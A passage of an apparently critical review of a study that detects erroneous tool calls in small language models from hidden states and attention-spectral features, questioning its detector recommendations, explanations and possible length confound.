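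| Model | Hidden states | Spectral, by layer | Spectral, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues recommend different detectors for different model sizes, but their data don't support such a precise rule. Each test set has only about 110 to 150 calls, and the confidence intervals of the two best detectors overlap for every model. Combining hidden states with spectral measures brought no reliable improvement, which suggests that the two mostly detect the same errors.

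A second experiment used only Llama models, with about 437 calls each and measures from eight layers. The hidden-state probe scored highest at every size, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.92. The layer-by-layer spectral classifier scored 0.570 at 1 billion parameters, 0.665 at 3 billion and 0.839 at 8 billion. Noël and colleagues attribute the low scores to using fewer layers. But eight layers is half of the 1-billion model's 16, and the classifier's score on that model still fell from 0.918 to 0.570, which is little better than guessing. This sensitivity to the setup is a concern for anyone who wants to use the detector.

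The explanation for the failure in Phi-4 Mini is also doubtful. Noël and colleagues blame grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys, and advise against using the summarised classifier on models that have it. But the Llama 3 models also use it, as they note, and the summarised classifier was the best detector for Llama 3.1 8B.

Text length could contribute to the spectral scores as well. One of the five measures is the sum of the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which for D − W equals the number of tokens minus the total attention tokens give to themselves. The classifiers therefore receive something close to the length of the text.

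The study also reports results without a trained classifier, although picking the best spectral measure still requires labels. In the five models tested, the best single measure had an AUROC of 0.767 to 0.874, while token probabilities, the simplest alternative, reached 0.51 to 0.67.

The version closest to a truly training-free test sets a threshold on λ2 in each layer from unlabelled calls and combines the layers' results by vote. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.81 across the seven models. If the scores of correct and wrong calls are normally distributed with equal variance, catching 90% of the wrong calls at these AUROCs would mean also flagging between half and two thirds of the correct ones.
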